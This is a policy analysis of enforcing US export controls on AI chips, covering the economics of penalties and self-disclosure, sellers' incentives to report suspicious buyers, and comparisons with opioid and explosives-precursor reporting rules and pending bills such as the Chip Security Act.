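The case of Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, gives a value for k. In 2021 and 2022 the company shipped about $126 million of equipment through Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List, without a licence. According to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), Applied Materials agreed to pay twice that amount, the most the law allows, so k is 2. A seller with a 10% margin would then profit from illegal sales if its chance of getting caught was below 5%. With a 70% margin, it would profit if that chance was below 35%.

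Supermicro's gross margin was 12.7% in the quarter to September 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*, so its break-even point was about 6%. In the last quarter of 2025, Supermicro reported a margin of 6.3%, so its break-even point was about 3%. NVIDIA reported a margin of 75.0% for the quarter to July 2026, so its break-even point was 37.5%.

These figures overstate how much more Nvidia has to gain from an illegal sale than a server vendor does. When Nvidia has more orders than chips, it can refuse a suspicious customer and sell the same chips to the next one in the queue, so the illegal sale gains it only what the smuggler pays above the normal price. If that premium is 5%, the break-even point falls from 37.5% to about 2.5%. A small reseller with only one buyer for a $50 million order would lose its whole margin by refusing.

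The value of k is also usually lower than 2. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* describes the Applied Materials penalty as uncommon, because BIS settles most cases for less than the maximum, often much less. For small sales, k can be higher than 2, since the maximum penalty for each violation is twice the sale's value or about $374,000, whichever is greater. A seller could therefore be fined almost 19 times the value of a $20,000 batch of ordinary chips. Peters told Congress in February 2026 that the current fines were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" and offered to work with lawmakers on the right level.

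Nobody outside the government can confidently estimate p, and sellers may guess badly. It is smaller than the chance that someone discovers the diversion, because the authorities must then hold the seller responsible. If they have a 20% chance of finding the diverted servers and then a 25% chance of holding the seller responsible, p is only 5%. A seller that can say its customer lied is much safer than Applied Materials, which made the unlicensed shipments itself.

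### Prison and export bans

For an individual, prison may matter more than any fine. BIS's *Part 764* sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. It gave Applied Materials a three-year ban, but suspended it on condition that the company keeps to the settlement, which includes two internal audits.

The threat of a ban deters large companies most. Suppose a vendor could earn $1 million on an illegal sale of $10 million and has a 1% chance of getting caught. The expected fine is only $200,000, so the sale looks attractive. If a ban would cost the vendor another $80 million in lost profit, the sale only breaks even, and a large exporter could easily lose more. A reseller that has just taken the biggest order in its history may have little other business to protect. Under this model, small resellers should therefore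 be more likely than large manufacturers to make illegal sales, which is consistent with the charges against the owner of EarthMade.

The damage to a company's reputation is harder to estimate. By May 2026, Supermicro had received a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, although prosecutors had not charged the company. Applied Materials said that the SEC and the Justice Department had closed their investigations without action, according to Freifeld and Ward.

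### Why sellers refuse quietly

A seller that refuses an illegal sale avoids fines, bans and bad publicity whether or not it reports the customer. Reporting also has disadvantages for the seller.

Prosecutors accuse three men of ordering 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 and naming false end users in Thailand (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). About 600 of the servers allegedly contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. An unnamed company's compliance controls stopped the deal, which would have earned about $17 million at a 10% margin. The group then tried to order another 500 servers, but that deal also failed. The authorities arrested the men in March 2026, almost two and a half years after the first order. Gerut does not mention whether the company that stopped the sale reported it to the government.

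The attention a report may draw to earlier sales is a larger cost to the seller than the time it takes to write. Suppose a seller has already sold a customer $20 million worth of servers and now has doubts about a new order. If a report raises the chance that BIS will penalise the earlier sales from 5% to 30%, and the fine would equal their value, the report costs the seller $5 million on average. If the customer had never bought anything from the seller, the report would cost almost nothing.

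Sellers are therefore probably much more willing to report strangers than established customers. This may explain why reporting seems to have worked better for vacuum pumps than for AI servers. The suspicious traders who contacted the pump manufacturer were sending speculative emails, while Megaspeed and Company-1 were buying billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

A seller can also lose a good customer by reporting them. If the company in the invented screening example reported all of the roughly 500 honest enquiries it flagged, and 2% of those customers found out and left, it would lose about ten customers.

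Competition between sellers can also encourage reporting. When a server vendor quietly refuses an order, a rival may fill it with identical Nvidia chips. But if the vendor reports the customer and BIS warns the whole industry, the rival loses the order too. A company that has already lost a suspicious customer to a competitor therefore has a selfish reason to report that customer and no sale left to protect, though it may also be tempted to exaggerate.

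### What counts as knowledge?

BIS can fine a company that ships goods without a required licence even if the company made an honest mistake. When a customer diverts goods that the seller exported lawfully, the seller's liability usually depends on what it knew. BIS defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. It infers this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning the facts. BIS once proposed to amend the definition (Federal Register, 2004), but the wording has barely changed since.

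The definition covers deliberate ignorance because people who avoid finding something out have usually guessed the answer, and because a narrower definition would be easy to evade. A vendor could tell its staff never to ask where servers were going and then sell to anybody. The more suspicious the customer, the more the vendor would gain from this policy.

Under the law, a seller can still be better off not asking some questions. In the screening example, an enquiry from a recently founded company had only about one chance in 63 of being illicit, which is far from a high probability. A seller that ignored the founding date would breach its duty to inquire, but BIS might struggle to prove that the seller knew of a diversion. If the seller did inquire and learned that another firm had sent the same list, the chance would rise to nearly one in two, and the seller would probably have to give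 up the sale.

A company gains more if it never compares its own records. Because of its database, the pump manufacturer had suspicions, and therefore duties, that a less careful competitor would not have had. BIS could call the competitor's lack of procedures self-blinding, but that would be harder to prove than if the competitor had given an instruction not to ask.

BIS's guidelines for setting fines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, reduce this advantage. Officials consider the quality of a company's compliance programme and whether the company should reasonably have known about the conduct from readily available information. A careless company can therefore expect a larger fine, but only if BIS finds a violation.

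Ignorance of American export rules proved expensive for Bosch, the German engineering company. Between 2020 and 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold Huawei about $72 million worth of sensors and software made outside the United States. The rules covered these products because of the technology used in the equipment that made them. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports that other companies repeatedly raised the possible problem with Bosch. One mentioned a $300 million penalty that BIS had imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate. Bosch's American export-control team had only two people, and the sales continued.

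### The terms for confessing

Bosch eventually reported itself, which made its punishment much lighter. The BIS guidelines, as they stood in August 2026, set these starting points for a fine:

| Seriousness | Company disclosed the violation | BIS learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to half the value of the sale | Up to the full value |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

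Officials then adjust the figure for factors such as cooperation and harm to national security. BIS's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) puts Bosch's fine at half the value of its sales, so k was 0.5, a quarter of the figure for Applied Materials. Disclosure halves the starting point, so it explains only part of this gap. The rest presumably reflects how serious BIS considered each case.

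The discount alone is a weak reason to disclose. A company that discloses pays half the penalty for certain, while one that stays silent pays the full penalty only if BIS finds out, so disclosing costs less on average only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. Disclosure is more attractive than this suggests because BIS treats a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating factor. It also generally settles minor disclosures within 60 days, with either no action or a warning letter.

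Under a more generous policy that the Justice Department introduced in March 2026, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that discloses its crime, cooperates and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Previously, such a company could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement without a fine in an export case, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control*. The company must tell the Justice Department as well as BIS, because telling only BIS generally earns no credit with prosecutors.

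Bosch was the first company to benefit in a national-security case. The Department of Justice (2026) calculated that Bosch had made a pre-tax profit of $11.4 million on the sales, about 16% of their value, and required the company to surrender it. BIS and the prosecutors credited the payments against each other, so Bosch paid about $36.2 million in total, roughly three times its profit. For a company with Nvidia's margin, surrendering the profit would have cost more than the fine.

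Companies that disclose their own violations can still be fined. The engineering firm Exyte paid $1.5 million after doing so. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warned that companies may prefer to deal with problems internally if the government treats those that come forward more aggressively. A disclosure also earns credit from BIS only if it arrives before the government has started an inquiry based on similar information from someone else. A company with doubts about a past sale therefore has a reason to disclose it quickly, particularly if a distributor, a freight company or a former employee also knows about it.

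### The terms for reporting others

A company gets far less for reporting somebody else. Under the regulations, a person who learns of a violation "may notify" BIS but is not legally required to. The extra punishment for silence applies only to a company's own violations.

If a company's information about others leads to enforcement action, BIS can count it in the company's favour when setting a later fine. Steptoe's *A Carrot and a Stick* notes that this holds even if the later case is unrelated. The credit helps only a company that later faces a fine itself. Suppose a vendor thinks it has a 5% chance of someday facing a $10 million fine, and expects the credit to reduce that fine by a tenth. The tip is then worth $50,000 to the vendor, which is little compensation if reporting the customer puts $1 million of annual profit at risk.

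The seller must also wait to see whether BIS acts on the tip, and usually hears nothing back. It would make more sense for BIS to give credit for a well-documented report regardless of the outcome, since the seller controls only the quality of the report. The guidelines leave some room for this, because they refer more generally to "substantial voluntary efforts to provide information".

There is modest evidence that the terms affect behaviour. BIS began to announce these policies in 2022. WTTL's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified* reports that over the following twelve months, significant self-disclosures rose by nearly 30% and industry tips that gave BIS usable leads rose by nearly 20%. However, Washington had recently introduced sweeping controls on Russia and on AI chips, which would have produced more violations to disclose and more suspicious customers to report even under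 the old policies. Without the underlying numbers, it is also unclear whether 20% means five more useful tips or five hundred.

### When employees and companies disagree

The model treats a company as one decision-maker, but the people inside it face different risks. A salesperson on a 1% commission would earn $100,000 from a $10 million order and would not normally pay any of the company's fine. A compliance officer earns nothing from the order and may lose their job if it turns out to be illegal. Paying both of them partly according to sales would save money on recruitment, but it would also give the compliance officer, the only person with a clear reason to refuse the order, a reason to approve it.

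After an illegal sale, the interests of the company and its managers can diverge further. The Justice Department's letter to Bosch protects the company but explicitly leaves individuals open to prosecution. A full disclosure to BIS must also identify everyone involved. Applied Materials no longer employs the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for its illegal shipments. A manager who approved an illegal sale can therefore lose their career or go to prison because of a disclosure that saves the company millions.

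BIS accepts a self-disclosure only if senior management has authorised it. This prevents a junior employee from disclosing on the company's behalf, but it gives the decision to people who may have approved the sale. If the employee reports to BIS without that authorisation, the company could lose its credit for self-disclosure, because BIS will already have the information from another source. A sensible board would give the decision to directors who had not worked on the order.

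The allegations against Liaw fit this pattern, with Supermicro's compliance team protecting the company and a co-founder allegedly protecting the sales.

### "No evidence" of diversion

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could hide one in a backpack. He also said that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

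Public evidence of possible diversion already existed when Huang made his remarks. Singapore had charged three men three months earlier, and Nvidia itself had asked Dell and Supermicro for spot checks in late 2024. The later guilty pleas by Hsu and Sun make his statement look worse, especially because many of the servers in Sun's case allegedly went to China in the weeks around it. The weight of the systems was not much of an obstacle, since freight companies routinely move heavier goods.

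Huang may have been talking mainly about the newest machines, or may have meant that nobody had yet proved a case in court, but "any AI chip diversion" is a broad phrase. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Republican senator Jim Banks and the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, called such statements "not simply wrong in hindsight" and asked the Commerce Department to determine whether Nvidia had misled officials. The Singapore investigation they cite is stronger evidence than the sharp rise in Malaysia's chip imports, because it bears directly on diversion, while the imports could also reflect the country's data-centre boom.

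A fine for one bad sale does not explain why a chipmaker would make such a statement. Nvidia was lobbying at the time against tighter export controls, which would affect all its foreign customers. A 1% loss of revenue in the quarter to July 2026 would have been $962 million, more than three times the Seagate penalty. A company in that position has a strong incentive to play down smuggling in public, even if it helps investigators in private.

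In May 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that the company's due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. This suggests that Nvidia has made reports that the public cases do not reveal, though Gerut does not connect the claim to a particular prosecution. The spokesperson also said that partners must commit to strict compliance and that Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems. Refusing support makes smuggled servers less useful, but it may also discourage their owners from sending in serial numbers that would reveal the diversion.

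Supermicro says it cooperated with investigators, and it had an internal investigation under way by May 2026. The important question now is whether senior managers can still overrule its compliance team, and the company could answer it by publishing the investigation's results.

### The dispute over self-policing

Companies have reasonable objections to doing more. Good compliance is expensive. Bosch added 66 people to its trade compliance staff after the Huawei sales, which would cost about $10 million a year, assuming $150,000 per person. That is almost as much as Bosch earned from the illegal sales in four years, although the new staff also protect the rest of its exports. Most of the customers that companies question will be honest, and some of these will buy elsewhere to avoid the trouble.

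Companies also argue that foreign rivals will take the business. Congress partly accepted this argument in 2018, when it wrote into the export-control law that one country's controls on widely available goods are generally less effective. The argument is stronger for ordinary chips than for Nvidia's best ones. Chinese buyers who pay smugglers a premium for Nvidia hardware evidently consider it better than local chips.

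Critics reply that companies cannot police sales they profit from. Greg Thomas, whose firm ChainSentry monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good". Thomas has a commercial interest in this view, but the model supports it for resellers with little to lose. FDD wants stronger due-diligence laws and limits on Chinese companies' access to American AI chips wherever those companies are. Banks and Warren want BIS to suspend active licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and Southeast Asian intermediaries until it has checked the end users in person.

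The critics are right that a seller's word is not enough to establish that its customers are honest. But a company's controls apparently blocked the $170 million order in 2023, which weakens any claim that sellers stop nothing. Banks and Warren want in-person checks, which would not depend on a seller's willingness to report customers but would require many more staff.

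## Would a legal duty or a reward produce better reports?

A legal duty would probably produce more reports about suspicious orders of AI chips, but many might be useless. American drug distributors have had such a duty since 1971. Some ignored it for years, and others sent reports that the government could not use. A reward would be more useful in a case like Supermicro's, where staff had suspicions and senior colleagues allegedly overruled them. Neither a duty nor a reward will achieve much if BIS lacks the people to read the reports.

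### What chip sellers must report today

American export rules impose no general duty to report a suspicious order. The BIS guidance on red flags allows a seller with unresolved doubts to drop the sale without reporting it to anyone.

The same regulations are stricter about boycott requests. If a customer asks an American company to join a foreign boycott that the United States opposes, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel, the company generally has to tell BIS even if it refuses. Reports on requests received in the United States are due by the end of the month after each quarter. In March 2024 BIS began to publish a list of parties that had made such requests. Congress and BIS have therefore already accepted that a company can be made to report an order it turned down. But a boycott request is easy to recognise because the customer has to write it into a contract or a questionnaire,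 whereas an order from a convincing front company looks like any other.

For chips, BIS has attached narrower duties to particular kinds of sale. One concerns high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes an exception that lets companies export some of this memory without a licence. Companies that use it must report to BIS any red flags they cannot resolve within 60 days. This comes close to a duty to report suspicions, but it covers only one component and only companies that use the exception.

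Chip foundries, which make chips that other companies design, have a larger duty under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS published this rule in January 2025, three months after TSMC reported the Huawei chip. BIS had found that designers could misstate a chip's capabilities, and that contracts might bar a foundry from examining the design file closely enough to check. Under the rule, foundries must therefore presume that any advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption with a statement from a designer that BIS trusts. It can also do so if it or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

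BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and foundries do not have to file reports about them. Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not yet approved but that are based in Taiwan or certain partner countries. If a foundry makes controlled chips for one of these, it must send BIS a quarterly report with the designer's name, address and contact person, the models and the quantities sold. It must also attach a completed questionnaire on whether the designer appears to be a genuine business, whether it is on a US restricted list, and whether there are red flags such as a freight forwarder as the final destination or a customer who is overpaying.

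These reports are routine, so the foundry can file them without suspecting anyone and avoids the embarrassment of accusing a customer. They also give BIS the records of honest sales it needs for comparison. But the reports can be slow. The first ones covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and were due on 31 May, so BIS might not have learned of a chip sold in early February until almost four months later.

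The presumption that a chip is controlled, rather than the reports, would have caught Sophgo, the Chinese designer whose order ended up in a Huawei processor. A company with its headquarters in China cannot be an authorised designer, so TSMC would have had to presume that Sophgo's chip was controlled unless it could confirm a low transistor count. The reports are aimed at future companies like Sophgo, which may set up their headquarters in Taiwan.

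The conditions for selling H200-class chips to China work differently again. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter has to give BIS a great deal of information before the sale:

- how many of the chips it has shipped to customers in the United States, since shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half that number
- a list of remote users located or headquartered in eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran
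- how the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from logging in
- confirmation that an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment.

The laboratory is a good addition because it has no stake in the sale. But it tests whether the chips match the exporter's description, and it cannot determine who will use them. The buyer provides the list of remote users, which is more relevant to diversion, but a buyer that means to rent the chips to a forbidden company will leave that company off.

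Finally, under the November 2026 rule, BIS will receive licence applications for most buyers in the five high-risk countries and, according to Morrison Foerster, exporters' reports on the exempt American buyers there. According to BIS, data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must also come forward and get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The only stated penalty for missing the deadline is vague: "future export restrictions".

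None of these provisions would require a server vendor to report an odd enquiry that it had refused, which is the kind of report that exposed the vacuum-pump buyers.

### The European duty to notify

European law goes further, but it requires exporters to report only certain uses. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, in force since 2021, covers goods that are not on the control list. An exporter that is aware that such goods are intended for any of three uses "shall notify" its national authority, which then decides whether the export needs a licence. The three uses are weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military purposes in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods.

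The maker of the frequency converters in the invented example would have to notify its government if it knew they were for an enrichment plant with a military purpose. Three limits reduce the usefulness of this duty. The exporter must be "aware", and a suspicion usually doesn't meet that standard. The duty applies to goods that the exporter "proposes to export", so a company that refuses the order probably doesn't have to notify anyone. And the listed uses are military, so a company that learned its servers were going to train a civilian chatbot in Shenzhen would have no duty under this article.

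Article 4 also lets each member state lower the threshold by requiring a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspicion. This involves the authority earlier, but again only if the company still wants to sell. In Europe, as in the United States, a manufacturer that drops a suspicious enquiry does not have to report it.

Malaysia, which figures in several of the AI chip cases, adopted a similar rule in July 2025. Anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips must have a permit, and the trade ministry cited a provision that requires 30 days' notice if the exporter knows or reasonably suspects that goods will be misused. Smugglers will not give notice, but the rule could still be useful against the freight companies and warehouses they hire, which can no longer say that they had no responsibility for what was in the boxes.

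### Sixteen reports in five years

The best evidence on a true duty to report suspicious orders comes from opioids. American manufacturers and distributors of controlled drugs must run a system to detect suspicious orders and report any such orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The regulation's examples are orders of unusual size, orders of unusual frequency, and orders that deviate substantially from a normal pattern. The duty applies whether or not the company fills the order.

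The distributors were better placed to spot diversion than most sellers of dual-use goods. Their customers were licensed pharmacies with known addresses, they had years of sales records, and simple arithmetic was enough to detect most warning signs, such as orders of millions of painkillers for a town of a few hundred people.

McKesson, one of the three largest distributors, paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and promised to do better. From June 2008 to May 2013, its Colorado operation processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 of them as suspicious, or one in 100,000. According to the Justice Department, all 16 were connected to one episode with a customer that McKesson had recently dropped. As the earlier model of a seller's incentives would predict, McKesson reported a customer whose business it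 had already given up and none that it still supplied.

In January 2017 McKesson, whose annual revenue was almost $200 billion, agreed to pay $150 million, then a record for such a case. The other terms may have hurt the company more, because it had to stop shipping controlled drugs from four distribution centres for years and accept an independent monitor.

A company can have a good detection system and still report almost nothing, as happened at Masters Pharmaceutical, a smaller distributor in Ohio. Its computer program held orders that looked unusual, but a federal appeals court found in 2017 that staff had often trimmed or deleted the held orders, or filled them without a proper investigation, when they should have reported them. The failure lay with people who could release an order without telling anyone outside the company, as in the allegations about Supermicro's compliance holds.

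Manufacturers had a duty as well. Mallinckrodt, a large maker of oxycodone, paid $35 million in a July 2017 settlement. It gave distributors refunds on discounted sales, and a distributor had to name the pharmacy to claim one. The company so had data on customers it never dealt with directly, much as chipmakers do through their distributors' point-of-sale reports. Mallinckrodt agreed in the settlement to search this data for suspicious sales further down the supply chain and report them to the DEA. No export rule puts the same obligation on Nvidia or Dell.

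### Reports that nobody could use

Distributors also sent the DEA large numbers of reports that did little good. For years, many had filed monthly lists of unusually large purchases after shipping the drugs. These lists arrived weeks late and mixed busy hospitals with corrupt pharmacies, which left the DEA to work out which purchases were suspicious. In December 2007, the DEA told every registered company by letter that such lists did not meet the requirement. It expected companies to report individual suspicious orders when they discovered them, and to investigate before shipping.

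The DEA was poorly organised to receive even the good reports. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had been sending reports to the agency's central database. The rest sent theirs to field offices, so an investigator in one state could not easily see what a distributor had reported in another. At the state level, the Charleston Gazette-Mail reported in 2016 that West Virginia's pharmacy board had stored thousands of suspicious-order reports without investigating them.

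The DEA also had a richer source. Manufacturers and distributors have to tell it about every sale of the most tightly controlled drugs, and the records for 2006 to 2012 covered 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills. The combined records showed the full pattern, but distributors could see only their own sales, and the DEA made limited use of the data while the crisis grew. The public learned what the data contained in 2019, after newspapers went to court.

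Congress tried to fix several of these problems in October 2018. The SUPPORT Act wrote the reporting duty into statute, ordered the DEA to build a central database for the reports, and raised the maximum civil fine for failing to report suspicious opioid orders from $10,000 to $100,000. It also required the DEA to show distributors how many other companies were supplying the same pharmacy and how much the pharmacy was buying in total. A distributor can now see when a pharmacy that places modest orders with it is placing the same orders with five competitors.

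The largest changes came from lawsuits by states and cities. In a settlement announced in 2021, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years. They also agreed to stop shipping suspicious orders, to keep sales staff out of decisions about which orders are suspicious, and to pay for an independent clearing house that would combine data from all three companies. These terms go further than the original regulation because they specify who makes the decision and what information that person has.

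They have also harmed honest customers. In March 2023 The New York Times reported that distributors were cutting off or delaying orders from pharmacies that had reached secret limits, including orders for drugs other than opioids. The limits are secret so that dishonest pharmacies cannot order just below them, but the secrecy also prevents honest pharmacies from planning around them, and some patients went without their medicine. The equivalent harm for chips would be much less serious, such as a university waiting an extra month for its servers.

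### Too many reports and too few

A fine for failing to report can produce silence and excess at the same time. Suppose an order has a probability q of being illicit. If it is, and the seller does not report it, there is a probability d that the authority finds out and imposes a fine F. Reporting costs the seller c. A seller who thinks only of money will report when:

q × d × F > c

Suppose the invented company that screens 10,000 enquiries uses BIS's online form at a cost of about $200 in staff time per report, a missed report carries a flat fine of $374,000, and d is 5%. The company will then report any enquiry with more than about a 1.1% chance of being illicit. If it has checked for both a recent founding date and a duplicate list, it will report the nine enquiries with both signs, which are far above 1.1%. It won't report the 499 with only a recent founding date, which have about a 0.8%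 chance each. BIS will receive nine reports, four of them correct.

If Congress then doubles the fine, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and the company reports all 508. BIS receives four more correct reports and 495 more false ones. The economist Előd Takáts described the same effect among banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). When fines for missed reports are too high, banks report so much that the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter.

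For a large existing customer the result is the opposite. If there is a 10% chance that the customer finds out and takes away $1 million of profit, reporting has an expected cost to the seller of about $100,000. The expected fine for silence is only $18,700, even if the seller is certain that the order is illicit. The seller will therefore stay silent, and would do so even if the fine were doubled. The same law would bring BIS reports about small, unfamiliar customers but not about large existing ones like Company-1.

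It would help if the fine rose with the size of the order, so that failing to report a $50 million customer cost more than failing to report a $20,000 one. It would also help if the authority judged companies on whether they properly examined the orders they did not report, which would remove the advantage of reporting every order. The DEA moved in this direction in 2020, when it proposed to let distributors either report an unusual order at once or take up to seven days to investigate it first.

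### Twenty-four hours for explosives

The EU's rules on explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that can also be used to make bombs, are simpler. Since February 2021, shops, wholesalers and online marketplaces have had to report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. They may refuse the sale, but they must report the attempt either way, which closes a gap in both American export rules and Article 4.

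The regulation lists signs that a shop assistant can notice. The customer may be unable to explain what the chemical is for, want an unusual quantity or combination, refuse to show identification, or insist on paying a large sum in cash. Several of these closely resemble the BIS red flags. The seller needs "reasonable grounds" for suspicion, which is a lower standard than awareness. Each member state must run a 24-hour contact point and hold awareness sessions for sellers and marketplaces at least once a year.

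In April 2015, when an earlier version of the rules required reports without delay, a DIY store in the Frankfurt area told police about a couple who had bought three litres of hydrogen peroxide under a false name. The store knew very little about the couple, but its report led police to watch them, search their home in Oberursel and find a pipe bomb. A court convicted the man of weapons and explosives offences in 2016 but could not establish that he had been planning an attack.

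The system's overall performance is harder to judge. One success like Oberursel proves little about the average report. The European Commission concluded in 2017 that sellers were reporting more suspicious transactions than before and that police were better able to investigate them. Member states must now send the Commission yearly counts of reports, but these counts do not show how many reports led to an arrest, how many were about gardeners, or how many suspicious sales nobody reported.

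The 24-hour clock starts only when the seller decides that a transaction is suspicious, so a seller that never makes that decision can't miss the deadline. The regulation partly addresses this weakness by requiring sellers to have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, as the opioid rule does, but McKesson had such procedures and still failed to report suspicious orders.

Fast reporting matters for AI servers, as it does for explosives, because the buyer can use them on arrival. But a hardware store usually loses nothing by reporting a stranger who wants a lot of peroxide, whereas a server vendor may be reporting its biggest customer. The store also sees the buyer in person, unlike a chip seller. A rule copied from the explosives regime would probably work well for speculative enquiries to distributors, but much less well for a large customer like Megaspeed.

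### Four points of failure

A seller may never see the diversion, may see signs of it without recognising them, or may recognise them and not tell anyone. If it does report them, the authority may do nothing with the report. Five proposals for AI chips each address some of these failures.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Through a House committee in March; candidate for the annual defence bill | Not seeing, not telling |
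| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Introduced in April 2025; not law | Not telling |
| Register of chip owners | Proposed by researchers | Not seeing |
| Protection for good-faith reports | BIS proposed a version in 2004; not in the rules | Not telling |
| Clearing house for enquiries | An idea for chips; exists for opioids | Not recognising |

Nothing in the last column is about reports that go unheard. That depends mostly on how many people BIS has.

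### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act combines a technical requirement with a duty to report. As introduced in May 2025, it would require anyone licensed or otherwise authorised to export advanced chips to tell BIS promptly if they obtain "credible information" that a chip is not at its declared location, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to spoof its security features.

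The technical part is meant to produce such information. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad. If the bill became law this month, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027. The May 2025 version allowed about half that time.

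According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the mechanism could be a site inspection, a statement from the company, or a signal from the chip that reveals roughly where it is. Commerce would choose among them. A signed statement would add almost nothing to the end-user certificate, because smugglers already provide signed statements. A location signal would be much more useful, because it would give the seller evidence that does not come from the buyer.

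Rehman, who claims no legal experience, points out that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. The criticism is fair because spot checks depend on surprise, as the replicas in the Supermicro case allegedly show. The bill leaves the details to Commerce, which could still require surprise visits in its own rules.

The main argument against the bill is that the technology may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so this is only the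 account of someone who wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence software makes it hard to believe that tracking the newest chips is infeasible, though a complete system would need far more, particularly for older chips.

A second, commercial objection is that foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American company. In July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip made for China, had a hidden backdoor. Nvidia publicly denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that building them in would invite hackers. The hacking argument is strong against a remote off-switch but weaker against a chip that only answers a location query, because the answer does not let anyone control the chip.

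Supporters have suggested ways to make the feature attractive. Cotton (2025), the Republican senator who introduced the bill in the Senate, urged the Commerce Department in a letter to work with willing companies to try anti-diversion software on chips going to Malaysia. A trial would show how many false alarms the software raises before anyone has to act on them. Shipments of chips with the feature could also get priority at customs, which honest buyers would value more than smugglers would. Cotton also wanted Washington to help Malaysia screen the owners of new data-centre companies.

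The reporting duty has gaps that better technology will not fill. It begins after the export, so it would not cover a suspicious enquiry or an order that the seller refused. It also applies only to exporters. In the Gatekeeper case, Lenovo sold to a Texas company inside the United States and needed no authorisation, so it would have had no duty to report what it knew. The term "credible information" also leaves room for the argument that stopped so many opioid reports. If a customer has not reported a single broken chip in a year, the vendor has reason to wonder whether the chips were diverted, but its lawyers could reasonably say that this is not credible information of diversion, so BIS would have to give examples of what qualifies.

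The bill's chances are fairly good. It is one of three chip-security bills that may go into the defence package. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks President Trump would have to sign almost anything in a bill that funds the military. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures pass, though this is a campaigner's guess and not a forecast for this bill alone.

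### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would reward individual informants. A person whose original information led BIS to collect a fine would receive 10% to 30% of it. The bill would also set up a secure way to submit tips, protect informants from retaliation by their employers, and pay for the programme out of export fines.

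On the $252 million that Applied Materials paid, the reward would have been between $25 million and $76 million. In a smaller case, the salesperson in the earlier example would earn $100,000 in commission on a $10 million order. If BIS later fined the company the value of the order, an informant would get $1 million to $3 million. Before counting the risk to the person's career, reporting would then pay better on average than the commission if the chance of a fine was above 10% for the smallest reward, or about 3% for the largest.

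A reward can reach people whom a legal duty cannot. An American law can hardly compel a reseller in Kuala Lumpur to report its best customer, but a warehouse worker there could send in photographs of the serial numbers. Smuggling takes many people. The Gatekeeper ring used freight staff, relabellers and an office full of technicians, and any of them might have reported it for a few million dollars. Smugglers who knew about the reward would also have to trust fewer people.

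The main drawback of rewards is the volume of tips they can attract. America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has run a similar scheme since 2011, received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The SEC has a specialised office to sort tips, while BIS agents already have more leads than they can follow. If rewards brought in even a tenth as many tips, BIS would need a good way to filter them before seeking more informants.

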